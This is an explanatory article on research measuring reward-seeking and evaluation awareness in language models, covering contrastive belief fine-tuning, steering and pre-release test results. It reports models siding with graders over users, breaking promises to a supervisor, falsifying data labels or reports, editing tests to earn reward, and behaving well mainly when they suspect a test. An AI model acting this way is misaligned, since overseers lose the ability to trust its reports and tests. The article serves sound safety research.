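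Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor that watches the model in use. A model may be more reward-seeking on coding tasks than in conversation. It can hack its reward without being reward-seeking, for instance out of a learned habit of skipping difficult tests. A reward-seeker can also behave well when it expects the grader to reward that. Reward-seeking describes what a trained model does, whereas an instrumental control incentive describes what would benefit an optimal agent.

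A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals its motive, but not reliably. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at different stages of training) reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So at least 7% of transcripts contained an action aimed at the grader but no reasoning about the grader. Training can also make the reasoning less informative, as happened in Google's run with a penalty on reasoning.

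### Why the researchers trained the belief in

The simplest way to test whether a model is pursuing the intended goal or the grader's approval is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one such test, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

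Other answers to such tests are much harder to interpret. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. Another decided that the stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Both models may have been trying to please whoever was really running the test, even though their answers look loyal to users or developers. A sentence in the prompt changes the model's beliefs about both the grader in the story and the real one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such tests can sometimes detect reward-seeking but cannot reliably measure it.

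They used synthetic document fine-tuning instead, which further trains the model on invented documents written as if some claim were true. The claims were arbitrary and often implausible, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops. The model would probably not have treated them as true if they had only appeared in a prompt. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 news articles, memos, academic papers and other texts, totalling some 10 million tokens. The documents described what an authority rewards or prefers but never how AI models behave, because the model could have imitated that behaviour whatever its motive.

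### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Changing only a model's belief about the grader was not enough to tell which goal the model was pursuing. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and starts to write them instead of ordinary loops. It may be seeking the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call this inference "belief transfer", and it spoiled their early experiments. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

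The contrastive version therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy trains on documents in which the preferences are the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with users.

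A small additive model helps to show what the gap contains. Write the log-odds of a comprehension, ln(p/(1 − p)), as

b + gG + uU

where G and U are +1 if the grader or the users prefer comprehensions and −1 if they prefer loops, g and u are the weights that the model gives to each, and b is its ordinary taste. The first copy has b + g − u and the second has b − g + u, so the gap in log-odds is 2(g − u). The model's taste in code cancels, along with anything else that the documents do equally to both copies. But the gap reveals only the difference between the two weights. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both authorities or that it cares about both equally.

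### Models with known aims

To check the method on models with known aims, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version followed the preferences of the authority it was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when those preferences were reversed.

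On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and that this version had learnt its role least well. Compared with the original model, it had moved towards users, as intended. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. It suggests that changes in the gap are more reliable than the sign of any single gap. The three models also learnt their aims from a fairly small set of examples, so their motives may be easier to identify than those a model develops over a long training run.

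### Changes during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They used three features of coding style with no right answer: whether code uses comprehensions or loops, whether it uses single or double quotation marks, and whether it catches errors or stops at them. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least. With six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies.

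Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, no matter which authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and in a test about broken promises, but mixed on tasks with an ethical dilemma and on longer programming exercises.

The comparisons without the grader rule out some other explanations. If training had made the model quicker to take sides between any two authorities, those gaps should have grown too. But the comparisons do not rule out that later checkpoints simply learn more from documents. Suppose the grader has a weight of 0.5 and every other authority 0.1. The gaps are then 0.8 with the grader and 0 without it. If a later checkpoint absorbs all the documents twice as well, every weight doubles, and the gaps become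 1.6 and 0. This roughly matches the observed pattern, although the model's priorities have not changed. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility separately. They also examined whether longer reasoning helps later checkpoints recall the documents, and concluded that neither explanation adequately accounts for the rise.

Another concern is that the documents about the grader may simply have been more convincing than the others. Højmark and colleagues argue that this could distort the gap at any one checkpoint but not the change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint was given the same documents. The argument works only if a more convincing document has the same advantage at every stage of training.

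### Broken promises

Coding style has no moral weight, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In their test, a model can finish a programming task only with a restricted tool, and to get the necessary access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed the two. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

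| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise differed by a factor of about 2 between the early copies and about 68 between the late ones. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learnt that the leadership wanted the task finished. Anyone who saw only those runs would have called it honest. A second test, in which a model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

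Unexpectedly, both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its level before the fine-tuning. This includes the set in which the grader rewards completion. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the discussion of honesty and promises in the documents made the model more honest in general. If so, the documents changed more than the intended beliefs. A general shift of this kind largely cancels in the gap, but it means that 40% and 87% are not estimates of what the original models would do if they held those beliefs.

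The results could also be explained without a side effect if the early checkpoint assumed from the start that everyone wanted the task finished. It would then have learned from each set of documents that one authority objected, and each set would have lowered the rate if the model cared about both. This explanation also fits the late checkpoint, whose rate stayed near its starting level when only the leadership objected but fell sharply when only the grader did, as expected if it cared mainly about the grader. A third set of documents, in which both authorities want the task finished, could distinguish the explanations. If the rate still fell, the documents must be making the model more honest in some other way.

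Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, so the published margins of error do not include random variation between fine-tuning runs. In five repeats of one coding-style setting with a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. Any two repeats shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent repeats would probably have varied more. Such variation is unlikely to explain a 78-point gap, but it could matter for the early checkpoint's 16-point gap.

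### Models that learnt to cheat, and a failed replication

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks where they could earn rewards by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues applied the same measurement to both, using documents that never mentioned this kind of cheating. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learnt to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had already judged from the training that gpt-oss-120b had developed the stronger tendency to hack.

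These results are encouraging because the measurement detected a difference that its designers had not created, but they don't show that learning to cheat caused the increase. The study compared models with and without the extra reinforcement learning, and the same amount of training on tests that nobody could edit might also have made the models more attentive to the grader. Training a third group that way would separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of extra training.

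The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one family of models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the model may not have adopted the invented beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because they had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. For now, it is safer to treat the rise as a finding about o3 than as a general pattern.

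Even a large gap doesn't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training that would change that goal. Both kinds of model follow the grader while the grader has power over them, so the contrastive test can't distinguish them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model could pursue reward for a whole training episode or only for a single action. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who examined o3's reasoning late in training says the correct reading is "we can't tell what it is", rather than the common view that the model was just seeking reward on the current episode.

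### Does the model know that it is being tested?

A reward-seeker has most reason to behave well when it thinks that someone is grading its behaviour. Good results on a safety test may therefore depend on evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is in a test. The route from recognition to behaviour has several steps:

signs of a test → belief that it is a test → belief about what the test rewards → behaviour

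Recognizing a test does not necessarily improve a model's behavior. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly infer that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. By the end of o3's capabilities training, its reasoning about tests was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it had concluded that it was being tested.

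*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures evaluation awareness. For unprompted awareness, a language model searches transcripts for any mention of a possible test, and people check what it finds. For prompted awareness, the researchers either show a model two transcripts and ask which is more likely to come from a test, or ask it after a task whether it has just been tested.

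They also separate awareness caused by the environment, for example when a simulated tool returns an unconvincing result, from awareness caused by the task itself. To do this, they collected records of their staff's everyday work with the coding agent Claude Code and reran the same tasks in their simulated environment. Any difference models could detect between the two had to come from the environment. Most tested models did no better than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But models could still distinguish the simulation from real work when its tasks gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Their reasoning often mentioned the unusually high stakes.

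Suspicion caused by the task may distort a test less. If a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide. This offers little reassurance about tasks that nobody yet gives models in real use, which Souly and colleagues acknowledge include many high-stakes ones.

Across the sabotage scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. The rates also depend on how conversations are counted, because the model that runs the simulation can rewind a conversation and try again if the tested model becomes suspicious. This selection is part of the reason the final version of each conversation contains less suspicion than the average version.

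Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. However, the two newer Claude models often refused tasks, which left them little opportunity for sabotage. The researchers also note that their tests would have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

### Changing what the model represents

Awareness and good behaviour could be linked without awareness causing the behaviour. The task could be a confounder, since high stakes could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. One way to test this is to change the model's awareness while keeping the task the same. The added prompt line that made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat less did this, but it also gave the model something new to interpret.

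Researchers can instead act on the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded the activity of six open models on 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. For each model, the researchers used the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt to define a direction in the model's internal space. They then scored how much the model represented any other prompt as a test by its position along that direction.

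At the best layer of every model, this score put a randomly chosen benchmark question and a randomly chosen real conversation in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The benchmark questions also differed from the conversations in subject and style, so the score may partly reflect those differences rather than whether the model was being tested.

The internal score hardly predicted whether a model's answers expressed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and across individual prompts the correlation between the score and expressed awareness never exceeded 0.19. In four of the six models, a random direction predicted expressed awareness at least as well as the score did. The absence of any mention of testing in an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has not detected the test.

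Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models, adding the direction to each model's activity as it wrote. Steering towards the "evaluator" side increased expressed awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way did little, since the models had expressed hardly any awareness to begin with. So the direction can affect what models write about tests, even though it does not predict this in ordinary use. The experiment did not test whether steering would also make the models less honest or less safe.

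According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 (the report a developer publishes about a model's testing) describes steering against the model's internal representation of a grader. The steering changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model may have been using that representation to earn reward, as a reward-seeker would. But its reward would also have fallen if the steering had damaged its general ability.

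Every intervention on a belief has difficulty meeting Woodward's conditions, which require that it affect behaviour only through that belief. A steering direction computed from 16 pairs of prompts may also carry the difference between a person and a machine, or between a casual and a formal exchange. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, strong steering made some models produce empty or degenerate answers. Fine-tuning on documents is gentler, but it changes the whole model, so researchers must assume that the new model resembles the old one in other respects. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the two models on unrelated tasks.

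Some checks can help narrow down what caused an effect. Researchers can steer in a random direction with the same strength, and any effect that this also produces cannot come from the belief. They can also test the altered model on tasks where the belief should make no difference. The contrastive design has an advantage over comparing a steered model with an untouched one, because both copies undergo the same kind and amount of fine-tuning, so only effects that differ between them can distort the gap.

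### Test results in late 2026

Apollo Research tests new models for several developers before release and summarises the results in *A Science of Scheming*. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra wrote about being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples. Because of this, and because it had only three days to test, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

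Voiced awareness could explain little of the improvement. Even if Astra wrote about being tested in 51% of the runs where it could falsify labels, and all the falsification happened in the other 49%, the rate in those runs would be 0.17%/0.49, or about 0.35%, still roughly a hundredth of the older model's rate. If evaluation awareness accounts for most of the improvement, Astra must often have recognised the test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues' results make that quite possible, at least in the open models they studied. The other explanation is that Astra really is much less inclined to falsify labels, and these data can't show which explanation is right.

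Apollo drew a similar conclusion in October about Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which misbehaved significantly less than earlier models but mentioned being tested significantly more often. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, Argon greeted the evaluators reading its reasoning, and it reasoned about being honest both there and in its final answer. A model that expects its reasoning to be read may still be honest, but its reasoning is weaker evidence of what it would do if it expected no readers.

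### Why more varied training may not help

Designers usually try to fix a wrongly learned goal by making training more varied. For example, if an agent has learned to run to the right instead of looking for a coin, they can move the coin around the level so that running right no longer reliably earns reward. But more varied training may strengthen reward-seeking. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what each new grader will reward earns full reward in every environment, so training does not correct its goal.

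Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to make such arguments quantitative. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Measuring these pressures would give researchers a shared way to test arguments that are still mostly qualitative.

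One such argument comes from *Physics of RL*, which hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simplified example, which comes from neither work, shows why this could happen. Suppose the log-odds that a model uses a strategy rise by 1 for every unit of training in which the strategy is rewarded, and training lasts 12 units. A trick that works in only one environment starts at log-odds of −2, a probability of about 12%. Reasoning about the grader starts at −8, or about 0.03%, but is rewarded in every environment.

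| | Trick for one environment | Reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 units in one environment | −2 + 12 = 10 | −8 + 12 = 4 |
| One unit in each of 12 environments | −2 + 1 = −1 | −8 + 12 = 4 |

With one environment, the local trick easily becomes more common than reasoning about the grader. With twelve, the model practices each trick too little for it to become common, and the probability of reasoning about the grader reaches 98%. *Physics of RL* uses a more careful toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant however unlikely it is at the start. The variety required follows roughly a power law in that starting probability.

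The argument assumes that reasoning about the grader helps in every environment and that local tricks do not carry over from one to another. Good habits such as reading the specification carefully also help in almost every environment, so varied training should favour them too. Which strategy training reinforces more depends on how likely each was at the start and how much reward it adds, and researchers would need to measure both on real training runs.

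Training a model to behave well may have the same problem. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* asks whether reward-seeking models are harder to align, since such training could change what a model believes about its graders without changing what it values. Either change would improve its behaviour in the tests used for training. Repeating the contrastive measurement before and after training could help distinguish them. A model that had only learnt that graders reward honesty should still break its promises once new documents convince it that graders reward something else.
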